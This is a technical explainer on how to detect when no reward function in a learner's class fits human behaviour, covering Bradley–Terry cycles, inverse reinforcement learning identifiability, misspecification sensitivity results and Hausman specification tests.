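# Detecting when no reward in a learner's class explains human behaviour: specification tests and predictive checks

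## What it means for no reward in the class to fit

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from what they do. The output is a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes or actions that people want more. Engineers use these methods when a good reward function is hard to write by hand. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention a robot arm that should grasp objects safely and a language model that should always speak politely. For either task, it is very hard to write a reward function that no system could maximise in some unintended way. A reward learner instead infers the reward function from human behaviour.

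A learner's reward class is the set of reward functions it can choose from. The class might contain every weighted sum of four features that an engineer picked, or every function a large neural network can express. The engineer fixes the class before any data arrive. Standard algorithms then return the member that best matches the behaviour, even when that match is poor. Detecting a poor match takes a separate check, and econometricians, Bayesian statisticians and roboticists have each devised some.

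### From behaviour to reward

People supply the evidence in several forms. In a demonstration, a person carries out the task. When the task has many steps, inferring the reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. In a correction, a person interferes with what a robot is doing, for instance by pushing its arm off course. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two outcomes.

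Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single formula can cover all of these. Each piece of behaviour counts as a choice from a set of options. For a comparison, the set holds the two outcomes on show. For a demonstration, it holds every course of action the person could have taken, and for a correction, every push the person could have given. The learner maps each option to the robot behaviour it would bring about, and so can attach a reward r to it. The probability of choosing option c is then

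P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′. A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. The constant β is the confidence parameter: at β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. For tasks of many steps, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual variant, which replaces r with the total reward a person can expect after taking an action and acting optimally from then on. The formula has lasted. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and corrections alike.

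A Bayesian learner uses the formula to infer rewards from choices. It starts with a prior probability for each reward function in the class, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that function, and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a small grid containing a rug and a goal. If a person prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, the learner can discard rewards under which crossing the rug is good. It learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there.

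With only two options on offer, the Boltzmann-rational formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item i has a score rᵢ and

P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)).

Equivalently, the log-odds of i beating j equal rᵢ − rⱼ. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A gap of 0.85 corresponds to winning about 70% of the time. Most reward models in language-model training, which are networks that score a language model's responses, use this model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method, which adds a small layer that outputs one number to a language model and adjusts the network until the responses people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.

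All of these formulas are behavioural models, which are assumptions about how a person's reward produces their actions. A reward class and a behavioural model together define a set of possible patterns of behaviour. The model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters produces the pattern people actually follow. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from outside reward learning, in which someone fits a bell curve to data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails. The fit still yields a mean and a variance, but no choice of mean and variance turns a bell curve into a Laplace distribution.

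### Three sources of misfit

The reward class may lack something people care about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm whose reward class includes distance to the table but not distance to the person standing beside the arm. When the person pushes the arm away from her body, the push also happens to lower it, so the robot concludes that she wants the arm closer to the table. Bobu and colleagues stress that for any model, not just one with hand-picked features, there will eventually be an action whose motive it cannot represent.

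A wrong behavioural model can do similar damage even when the reward class is rich enough. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a gridworld with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A simulated person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for the bottom because the top is beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality instead infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. Across the paper's simulated environments, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

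How much a wrong behavioural model matters in general is less settled. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) showed that small, adversarially chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate (2023) found that the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to at least moderate misspecification of some kinds, but Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that even a slightly wrong discount factor (how steeply the person devalues later rewards) can cause very large errors. The size of a misfit in behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error in the reward. In the worst constructed cases, a misfit too small to detect in realistic amounts of data could still make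 the inferred reward badly wrong.

The third source is pooling. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is not given to the learner as input, such as who is answering or which instructions they had. One of its examples is Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Raters judged which response was more helpful in one part of the dataset and which was less harmful in another. When a reward model is trained on both parts, its input does not include which standard the raters applied.

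Their other example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students. A small extension of this example shows why a single reward function may not fit pooled data. Suppose 80% of users rank essay tips above interview tips and both above grant information, while the other 20% rank grant information first, then essay tips, then interview tips. In the pooled data, essay tips always beat interview tips, and each beats grant information 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two items with the same win rate against a third must have the same score, so essay tips and interview tips should each win half of their comparisons with each other. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can therefore reproduce the pooled win rates, even though each user's ranking is consistent and so is the ranking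 produced by majority vote.

These sources overlap. If a person judges differently when tired, one researcher might attribute the misfit to a missing feature, another to a flaw in the behavioural model, and a third to hidden context.

### What ordinary learning does when nothing fits

Most reward learners use either maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, or the Bayesian updating described above. Both have well-understood behaviour under misspecification, and the key quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If g is the true distribution of the data and f is the model's, the divergence is

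D(g‖f) = E[log(g(X) / f(X))],

the average of the log-ratio over data X that really come from g. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Stanford University's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) briefly explain why this quantity determines where maximum likelihood converges. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of a candidate f approaches E[log f(X)], which equals E[log g(X)] − D(g‖f). The first term is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest likelihood has the smallest divergence from the truth. The learner therefore finds the truth if the model contains it, because the smallest divergence is then zero, and otherwise converges just as steadily to the closest wrong member, whose parameters statisticians call pseudo-true. Fortunati and colleagues trace the result to Peter Huber in 1967 and credit Hirotugu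 Akaike with spotting the link to KL divergence in 1972. The standard reference is Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models", in Econometrica (1982).

"Closest" here means closest in predicted behaviour. Nothing in the divergence measures how far the inferred reward lies from what the person wants.

Bayesian updating leads to the same result. After n observations, the log of the ratio of two members' posterior probabilities is roughly n times the difference between their divergences from the truth. The probability of any member even slightly further from the truth than the best one therefore shrinks exponentially fast. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a limited set of parameter values. He noted that this set may contain more than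 one point and that the posterior need not converge within it. In the common case where a single member is closest, the posterior concentrates on that member.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) points out that a prior that puts all its probability on the model yields a posterior that does too, even when the truth lies outside the model. The width of the posterior is also unreliable. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) consider a learner that estimates a mean and assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, the learner's 95% interval is a third as wide as it should be and covers the true mean only about 49% of the time.

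A reward learner can thus track its uncertainty over every reward in its class and still be badly wrong. Its posterior spreads probability over those rewards and assigns none to the possibility that they are all wrong. Bobu and colleagues point out that, in robotics, methods that track uncertainty treat human input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without considering whether any of them is.

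### Three items in a circle

The smallest example in which no reward fits needs three items. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. Because the items are in symmetrical positions, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. This agrees with a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which shows that Bradley–Terry learning ranks items by their average win rate against the alternatives (their Borda count, after the voting rule). Here each item wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, so all three average 50%.

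More data doesn't reduce the divergence between the truth and the best fit, which stays at about 0.082 per comparison, but it does narrow the posterior. Suppose the learner starts with a weak prior and the observed win rates are exactly 70%. The learner's 95% interval for the chance that A beats B, which is truly 70%, runs from roughly 42% to 58% with 100 comparisons of each pair, and from about 49.2% to 50.8% with 10,000.

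A population with no preference among the three items would produce the same equal scores and nearly the same narrow posterior. Someone who saw only the learner's output could not tell people who don't care from people with strong preferences that run in a circle. Telling them apart requires comparing the data with the fitted model's predictions.

The comparison works because the Bradley–Terry model has a testable restriction, a pattern that every member of the class implies and that data could contradict. In the model, log-odds are score differences, so the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. In the cycle, each is about 0.85, and they sum to 2.54. With only two items, the model has no such restriction, because a single score difference can reproduce any win rate strictly between 0 and 1.

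### What a test of fit tests

A specification test turns such a comparison into a decision. Its null hypothesis, the claim it can reject, is that the model is correctly specified. In the example, this means that some set of three scores generates the win rates. The analyst measures the discrepancy between the data and the model, such as how far the three log-odds are from summing to zero. The p-value is the probability of a discrepancy at least that large if every assumption of the model were true. The analyst rejects the model if the p-value is at or below a cut-off, often 0.05, chosen before seeing the data.

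The size of the test is the rate at which it rejects a correct model, and its power is the rate at which it rejects a wrong one. A cut-off of 0.05 should hold the size to 5%. Power depends on how the model is wrong and how much data there is. This test's power against the 70% cycle approaches 100% as the number of comparisons grows, but it has no special power against misfits that leave the sum of the log-odds at zero.

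*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) warns against several misreadings of p-values. A large p-value shows only that the data are not unusual under the model, not that the model is right. In a very large study, a trivial violation of the model's assumptions can produce a tiny p-value. The test covers every assumption behind the calculation at once, so a small p-value does not identify which one failed.

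In reward learning, a test of fit always tests the reward class together with the behavioural model, which links reward to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner and prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. A less contrived example is that a person who perfectly maximises a reward acts identically to one who perfectly minimises its negative. Data can therefore contradict a reward only once the analyst commits to a behavioural model, and if the test then rejects, either the reward class or the behavioural model may be wrong.

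The structure of the problem can sometimes narrow down why no reward fits. In the three-item cycle, the reward class already contains every possible assignment of scores, so a bigger network would not improve the fit. Pooling people with different rankings can't explain the cycle either. Any one ranking can satisfy at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three win rates in a pool of rankings average at most two thirds and cannot all be 70%. The same bound holds if people choose noisily according to a Bradley–Terry model, because that is equivalent to drawing a new ranking for each comparison. The remaining explanation is that people's standard of judgement depends on which pair they see, as when they compare A with B on accuracy, B with C on length and C with A on tone.

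The robot arm is the more typical case. When someone pushes the arm sideways in a way that makes little sense as a request about the table, they may care about something the robot has no feature for, or they may be clumsy. Bobu and colleagues' robot estimates β from each push and treats a low value as a sign that a feature is missing, but clumsiness would also lower the estimate.

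## What theory says behaviour can reveal

A test can reject a model only if the model rules something out. The Bradley–Terry model rules out nothing with two items, and rules out cycles with three. In a task of many steps, a person makes a choice in every state they visit. Whether those choices can contradict a wrong model depends on how freely the reward function may vary. If it may vary with both state and action, it can fit almost any behaviour perfectly.

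### A reward that fits any policy

A multi-step task has states, actions, and dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state s′ after an action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that a person in state s takes action a. In one common behavioural model, closely related to the Boltzmann-rational one, people are soft-optimal, meaning that they maximise total discounted reward plus a bonus at each step for the entropy, or randomness, of their choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) explains that economists describe the same model differently, with people maximising reward exactly but also responding to random influences that the analyst cannot see.

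Two equations define soft-optimal behaviour. Here γ is the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, and V is the soft value function, the best total a person can expect from a state onwards with the entropy bonus included:

V(s) = log Σ exp(r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]), summing over the actions a,

π(a|s) = exp(r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)] − V(s)).

With finitely many states and actions, the first equation has exactly one solution V for each reward function. Now take any policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state, and set

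r(s,a) = log π(a|s).

If V = 0 everywhere, the right-hand side of the first equation is the log of the sum of π(a|s) over all actions. That sum is 1, so its log is 0 and V = 0 is the solution. The second equation then gives exp(log π(a|s)) = π(a|s), so the policy is exactly soft-optimal for this reward.

To see why this works, suppose a person at a junction turns left 70% of the time and right 30%. The rewards for the two turns are the natural logs of those probabilities, −0.36 and −1.20, and their weighted average is −0.61. The entropy bonus for a 70–30 split is +0.61. The average reward and the entropy bonus cancel in the same way in every state, so the future is always worth zero. Each choice therefore depends only on its immediate reward, which only restates how often the person makes that choice.

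*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this solution the "trivial optimum" and uses it as a first step towards estimating more meaningful rewards. It also notes that when people are not soft-optimal, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the one they have. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) points out that the Boltzmann-rational model is just as flexible. To obtain a reward under that model, the analyst treats log π(a|s)/β as the long-run value of each action, then subtracts the discounted value of the best next action.

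No test can reliably reject such a class. Every policy that gives each action a positive probability belongs to the null hypothesis, so a test at the 5% level rejects any such policy at most 5% of the time, however much data there is. The class can therefore perfectly fit behaviour produced by habits, false beliefs or biases. It still implies that a person's choice in a state does not depend on how they got there, but an analyst can remove that restriction too by counting the whole history as part of the state, as Armstrong and Mindermann mention.

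### What restores testability

With S states and A actions, a policy has S × (A − 1) free probabilities, because those in each state sum to one. Each reward in the class has S × A values, but S of these degrees of freedom have no effect on behaviour. Van der Laan and colleagues note that adding c(s) − γ·E[c(s′)] to the reward, for any function c of the state, doesn't change the policy. That leaves S × (A − 1) adjustable numbers, exactly as many as there are probabilities to match, so removing even one would make the class testable.

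Econometricians often use a normalisation to choose among rewards that explain the same behaviour, such as giving "do nothing" a reward of zero in every state. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, exactly one of these rewards meets that condition. The normalisation therefore makes the reward unique without making the model testable. Further limits on the reward make the model testable.

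One such limit is to let the reward depend on the state alone. The reward then cancels out of any comparison between two actions in the same state:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ·(E[V(s′)] after a − E[V(s′)] after b).

If reward depends only on the state, actions matter only through where they lead, so the model predicts that people choose two doors into the same room equally often. Suppose one hallway leads to rooms X and Y, another to Y and Z, and a third to Z and X. The log-odds of choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X must sum to zero, as in the Bradley–Terry model. People who make each of these choices 70% of the time violate this restriction, but the log π reward fits them exactly because it also depends on the action. With S states and A actions in each, state-only rewards leave at least S × (A − 2) + 1 restrictions to test.

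A reward class built from a few fixed features restricts behaviour in a similar way. If a robot arm's rewards depend only on its distance from the table, two pushes that leave the arm at the same height must be equally likely. If a person nearly always pushes the arm away from herself rather than towards herself, and both pushes would leave it at the same height, no reward in the class explains her behaviour.

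An analyst can also observe the same person under several sets of dynamics and require one reward to fit them all. Each environment has its own log π reward, but there may be no single reward equivalent to all of them. For instance, if two actions both end the task in each of two environments, one reward can fit both environments only if the odds between those actions are the same in each. Combining environments also narrows down which rewards fit, a result that Skalse and Abate credit to Cao and colleagues (2021).

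These limits may not hold for the person being studied. For example, someone may prefer the stairs to the lift even though both lead to the same floor, and a test would then be right to reject state-only rewards. The natural remedy is to let the reward depend on the action too. But an analyst who makes the class more flexible after every rejection ends up with one that no data can reject. A large neural network that takes both state and action as input is close to such a class from the start.

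### Tasks that no reward expresses

Exact optimality is a stricter behavioural model, and it rules out some patterns of behaviour even when the reward may depend on both state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of courses of action. It proves that, under each definition, there are tasks that no Markov reward (one that ignores history) can express.

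A simple case has two states and two actions. The designer wants each action used in exactly one state and doesn't care which state, so two of the four possible policies are acceptable. If both of these policies are optimal, then either action is optimal in each state, so the two unacceptable policies, which use the same action in both states, are also optimal.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the full optimal set for some Markov reward exactly when it consists of every policy that chooses, in each state, from a fixed list of actions for that state. No Markov reward can therefore express "always go in the same direction", because if going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, so is going north in some states and east in others. Nor can a Markov reward make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only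 optimal policy.

Abel and colleagues also devised an algorithm that takes an environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. It first computes how often each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, visits each state, with later visits discounted. It then solves a linear program in which the rewards are the unknowns. The constraints make all acceptable policies equally good and each of these neighbouring policies worse by at least ε, and the program maximises ε. If the maximum is positive, the algorithm returns the reward. Otherwise, none exists. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

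Such failures are common in small examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward fit some of the sets. The share of sets that a reward could fit fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and rose when those policies only had to beat all the others and could differ slightly in value among themselves.

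A version of the algorithm searches for one reward that works in several environments. Abel and colleagues proved that such a reward may not exist even when a task has a suitable reward in each environment separately, so requiring a shared reward can add a restriction.

The algorithm does what a specification test tries to do, but it needs the exact dynamics and a complete list of what is acceptable, which behaviour rarely supplies. Watching someone walk straight north one day and straight east the next shows that both are acceptable, but not that turning is unacceptable. Long records can still help. If a person leaves each square in all four directions equally often but never turns during a walk, their next step depends on their previous one, and no policy based on position alone produces that pattern. An easy repair in this case is to include the direction of travel in the state and penalise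 turns.

### Why a good fit does not establish the reward

So far the behavioural model has been fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a learner that must also infer the planner, which turns rewards into behaviour. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of the person's policy, so further observation could not improve its predictions. Several degenerate explanations still fit as well as the true one. In one, the planner produces the person's policy whatever the reward. In another, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. A third reverses the signs of both, so the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

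The log π reward is a version of the "1 for whatever the person does" reward for noisy behaviour. All these planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour, so neither a measure of fit nor new observations of the same policy can distinguish them. Observing the person in more environments does not distinguish them either, because the planner may be irrational in any way.

A learner cannot identify a person's reward just by preferring the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Any program that produces a fitting pair can also compute the person's policy by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines turn that policy into one of the degenerate pairs, so these are about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also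 adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

They argue, less formally, that an explanation people would find reasonable must be longer, because it would have to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate and why the effect is smaller for wine. This argument is plausible but not proven. The formal part also depends on the programming language, since someone could contrive one in which the true pair has the shortest program. The sign reversal is harder to avoid this way, because any ordinary language can express a minus sign briefly.

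For any policy a machine adopts without knowing the reward, some reward function makes its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable total reward) at least half the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need "normative assumptions", assumptions about people's rewards or rationality that observation alone cannot supply.

One way to supply the missing information is to collect behaviour from people whose rewards are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider et al., 2025) trains a model on pairs of behaviour and reward to predict rewards directly from behaviour, even when the behaviour is far from optimal. It proves that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, the method predicts rewards as well as the behaviour allows. But the relation between behaviour and reward must stay the same after training. If people start doing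 the same things for different reasons, behaviour alone won't reveal the change.

### When a wrong behavioural model does harm

In practice, most learners use a single behavioural model that is only roughly right. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors each standard model tolerates. They assume that the learner finds a reward that predicts the person's behaviour exactly, and they exclude behaviour that the learner's model could not produce, so their theorems cover only errors that still allow a perfect fit.

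What behaviour can reveal depends on what the inferred reward must get right. Suppose it only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality and has an unrestricted reward class then succeeds whenever the person gives every action some probability and the optimal actions the highest probability. For example, a person meets this condition if they pick the best of four actions 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. The condition fails when a person underestimates a danger and so usually takes the wrong action.

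If the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, including bad ones, the learner can be wrong only about β. A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error, even if the inferred reward only has to have the right optimal policies. Under all the standard models, a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can produce a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

These yes-or-no results leave open the possibility that small errors in behaviour cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where one is effectively the negative of the other. If the behavioural model is continuous, so that tiny changes in reward cause only tiny changes in behaviour, and the reward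 class contains every reward of some fixed magnitude, then no limit on the size of an error in behaviour, however strict, guarantees a distance below 1.

Someone with a very slight preference for one course of action and someone with a very slight preference against it both behave almost at random. Their rewards are opposites, but a tiny change in behaviour can make one act like the other.

The discount result has a different cause. Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 950 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For a person with a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty counts as 950 on entering, so the visit has a net value of zero. With a discount factor of 0.94, the penalty would count as only 940, and each visit would have a net value of 10. Multiplying both the reward and the penalty by 1,000 raises that value to 10,000 but leaves the first person's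 behaviour unchanged. However close two different discount factors are, some reward functions contain terms that cancel under one and dominate under the other. Skalse and Abate proved that the resulting distance can reach 0.5 or come arbitrarily close to it. Assuming the wrong dynamics has the same effect.

### Why the optimistic results differ

Hong and Bhatia reported a negative and a positive result. The negative result is a theorem about tasks with continuous actions. For any dataset and any limit on the model's error, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model by no more than that limit in every state. Every recorded action is the most likely one for this person, yet the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest value possible. They do this by altering the person's action probabilities only in a tiny range around the recorded actions.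 In their worked example, this multiplies the relative probability of those actions by a billion, but only when the reward parameter is below 0.001. They consider such a person unlikely to exist.

The positive theorem requires the probability of each action to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, the log-probability must curve downwards by at least a fixed amount c in every direction. For example, if raising the reward for chocolate makes vanilla less likely, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the KL divergence between what the person does and what the learner's model predicts for the person's true reward.

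Hong and Bhatia's assumption of strong log-concavity accounts for much of their disagreement with Skalse and Abate. In an unrestricted class, adding c(s) − γ·E[c(s′)] to the reward changes it without changing any probability. That direction has no curvature, so the positive theorem does not apply. Hong and Bhatia also assume that a single reward fits best, and they measure error as the distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be misleading. Doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing the ranking of policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

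The experiments by Hong and Bhatia also used very small reward classes. In their gridworlds, the learner had to infer one number, the value of the goal. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad. Ten people played the game, and because they misjudged gravity, they often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position shrank as the learner's model of the players moved from near-optimal play towards a policy trained to imitate them. This is good evidence that better human models help when the reward has one unknown number, but little evidence that they help when it has thousands.

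Even where the positive theorem applies, its guarantee can be weak. When the discount factor is wrong, Hong and Bhatia bound the divergence by 2·A·R/((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) times the difference between the two discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, where A is the number of actions and R the largest reward. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the bound is about 27. By comparison, the divergence for the 70% cycle was 0.082.

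A test of fit also can't show that the divergence in the theorem is small. The test compares the person's behaviour with the model's prediction for the best-fitting reward, but the theorem uses the prediction for the true reward, which the analyst doesn't know. A wrong reward can fit perfectly even when the model's prediction for the true reward is far off. Hong and Bhatia warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone knowing.

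### Options the person never had

Every formula for choice also depends on a list of options, and the learner may have the wrong list. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy wrapping, and overlooks a cheaper packet nearby that has more peanuts but dull wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets concludes that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

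If the person does something not on the robot's list of possible actions, the robot can easily detect that the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it then fall back on some safe behaviour. They studied the cases where this never happens. In simulated gridworlds with patches of lava, they varied which routes the person could demonstrate and which were on the robot's list. They then measured how much worse the robot did, by the true reward, than it would have done with the correct list.

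The wrong list usually made little difference. The median loss was zero for every type of error, and for some types the robot did slightly better on average. Freedman and colleagues also proved that the expected loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped.

The harmful type occurs when each list contains routes that the other lacks and the best route is only on the robot's list. The mean loss was then 2.06 and the largest 24.7, compared with a mean of 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's routes plus the best route. In the worst cases, the person picked the least bad of several routes through lava. Every other route on the robot's list was better, so the robot inferred that the person wanted to walk through lava.

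Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards long lists of the options a person could have chosen. That should reduce the harm, but it makes detection harder, because people will less often do something that isn't on the list.

### Detectable misfit and harmful misfit

A test can reject a model whose errors do no harm. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C but presses the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, whichever pair is shown. The preferred item then wins 90% of the time in every pair, including A against C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, A should beat C almost 99% of the time. The best-fitting model predicts about 84% for A over B and for B over C, and 96% for A over C. With enough data a test will reject this model, but its scores rank the items correctly.

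The peanut shopper is the opposite case. Suppose they buy the flashy packet on 98% of visits. With only two packets there is no restriction to test, so even ten thousand visits could not produce a rejection, although the inferred preference is backwards. Moving the cheap packet to eye level could expose the mistake. If the shopper then switches, no single reward based on price, wrapping and quantity can explain both sets of purchases.

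## Hausman, RESET and other specification tests

Testing the learner's model of the peanut shopper required purchases from two differently arranged shelves, because the model could fit any purchases from one shelf. Econometricians have general procedures for finding contradictions between a model and data. Some procedures compare two estimates of the same weights, and others check whether adding terms to a fitted model improves it.

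### Comparing two estimates of the same reward

Jerry Hausman's test compares two estimates of the same quantity. The first is efficient, meaning it has the smallest possible variance, but only if the model is right. The second is less precise but consistent, meaning it approaches the true value as data accumulate, even if a particular assumption fails. If the assumption holds, the two estimates should differ only by chance. Hausman set out the method in a working paper, *Specification Tests in Econometrics* (1976), and the journal version (1978) became one of the most widely cited papers in econometrics.

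Suppose a reward learner estimates how much weight a shopper puts on attractive wrapping, on the assumption that the shopper considers every packet on the shelf. All the purchases together give a weight of 0.80, with a standard error of 0.05. On some visits the shelf held only two packets, side by side, so the shopper almost certainly noticed both. Those visits alone give a weight of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.13. With b₀ for the efficient estimate, b₁ for the robust one, and V₀ and V₁ for their variances, the statistic is

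H = (b₁ − b₀)² / (V₁ − V₀) = (0.50 − 0.80)² / (0.0169 − 0.0025) = 0.09 / 0.0144 = 6.25.

If the model is right and the sample is large, H follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. H would then exceed 6.25 about 1.2% of the time, so a test at the 5% level rejects the assumption that the shopper considers everything.

The subtraction in the denominator may look wrong, because the variance of a difference between two independent estimates is the sum of their variances. But these estimates share data. Hausman justifies the subtraction with a short lemma. Let q = b₁ − b₀. If the model is right, q averages zero, so b₀ + t·q is also an unbiased estimate for any number t. Its variance is

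V₀ + 2t·C + t²·V(q),

where C is the covariance between b₀ and q. If C were not zero, a small t of the opposite sign would bring this variance below V₀. That is impossible, because b₀ already has the smallest variance, so C must be zero. Since b₁ = b₀ + q, it follows that V₁ = V₀ + V(q), and so V(q) = V₁ − V₀.

Without the two-packet visits, the shopper's remaining purchases imply a weight of about 0.85 with a standard error of 0.054. These purchases do not overlap with the two-packet visits, so here the variances of the two estimates do add. The squared difference between the estimates, divided by the sum of their variances, is again 6.25.

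To compare several weights at once, the analyst replaces the squared difference with a vector of differences and the variances with covariance matrices:

H = (b₁ − b₀)′ (V₁ − V₀)⁻¹ (b₁ − b₀).

The reference distribution then has as many degrees of freedom as there are weights.

### Choosing the second estimate

The test has little power when the second estimate is imprecise. In the example, the difference has a standard error of 0.12, so a test at the 5% level would detect a true gap of 0.24 only about half the time. Hausman recommends checking this standard error whenever the test fails to reject. A small difference is reassuring if its standard error is also small, but a large standard error means that the test could easily have missed a real gap. In *Increasing the Power of Specification Tests*, Woutersen and Hausman (2018) simulated a regression that violated the assumption under test.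 With 200 observations, the standard version rejected 13% of the time, while a revised version, which estimates the variance of the difference more tightly when the model is wrong, rejected 34%.

The two estimates must also respond differently to the failure. If flashy wrapping draws the shopper's eye even when there are only two packets, both weights may be wrong by the same amount, and then no amount of data will reveal a difference between them.

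For a reward learner, the natural second estimate depends on the suspected fault. If people may plan only a few steps ahead, the analyst can compare weights estimated from all demonstrations with weights estimated from tasks that end within a few steps. If raters may care about something outside the reward class that the analyst can measure, the analyst can compare weights estimated with and without that feature. Hausman points out that this second comparison is often hard to make because the omitted variable is unobservable or nobody has collected data on it.

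A Hausman test can also check for bias from differences between raters. The manual for Stata's *hausman* command gives an example using the wages of 4,710 young American women, each observed in several years. One estimate assumes that unmeasured differences between the women are unrelated to their age, marital status and work experience. The other drops this assumption and compares each woman only with herself. The estimated effect of a year's experience on log wages is 0.043 under the first method and 0.038 under the second. The gap is modest, but with 28,494 observations the test statistic for all three effects together is 260, a decisive rejection of the first method's assumption. The same test would suit a reward learner trained on scores out of ten. If generous raters happen to see longer responses, pooling the data will overstate the value of length, and comparing scores within each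 rater will avoid this bias.

However, the lemma's efficiency assumption may not hold in reward learning. Stata's manual warns that it fails when data are clustered or weighted, and preference data are clustered whenever one rater supplies many judgements. Penalties on large weights and early stopping, both common in training neural networks, also prevent the fitted model from being the efficient estimate the lemma requires. Even in ordinary regressions, the estimated V₁ − V₀ can be negative. In one of the manual's examples, with only 45 people in the smallest category, H itself is −0.18, although a squared distance cannot be negative.

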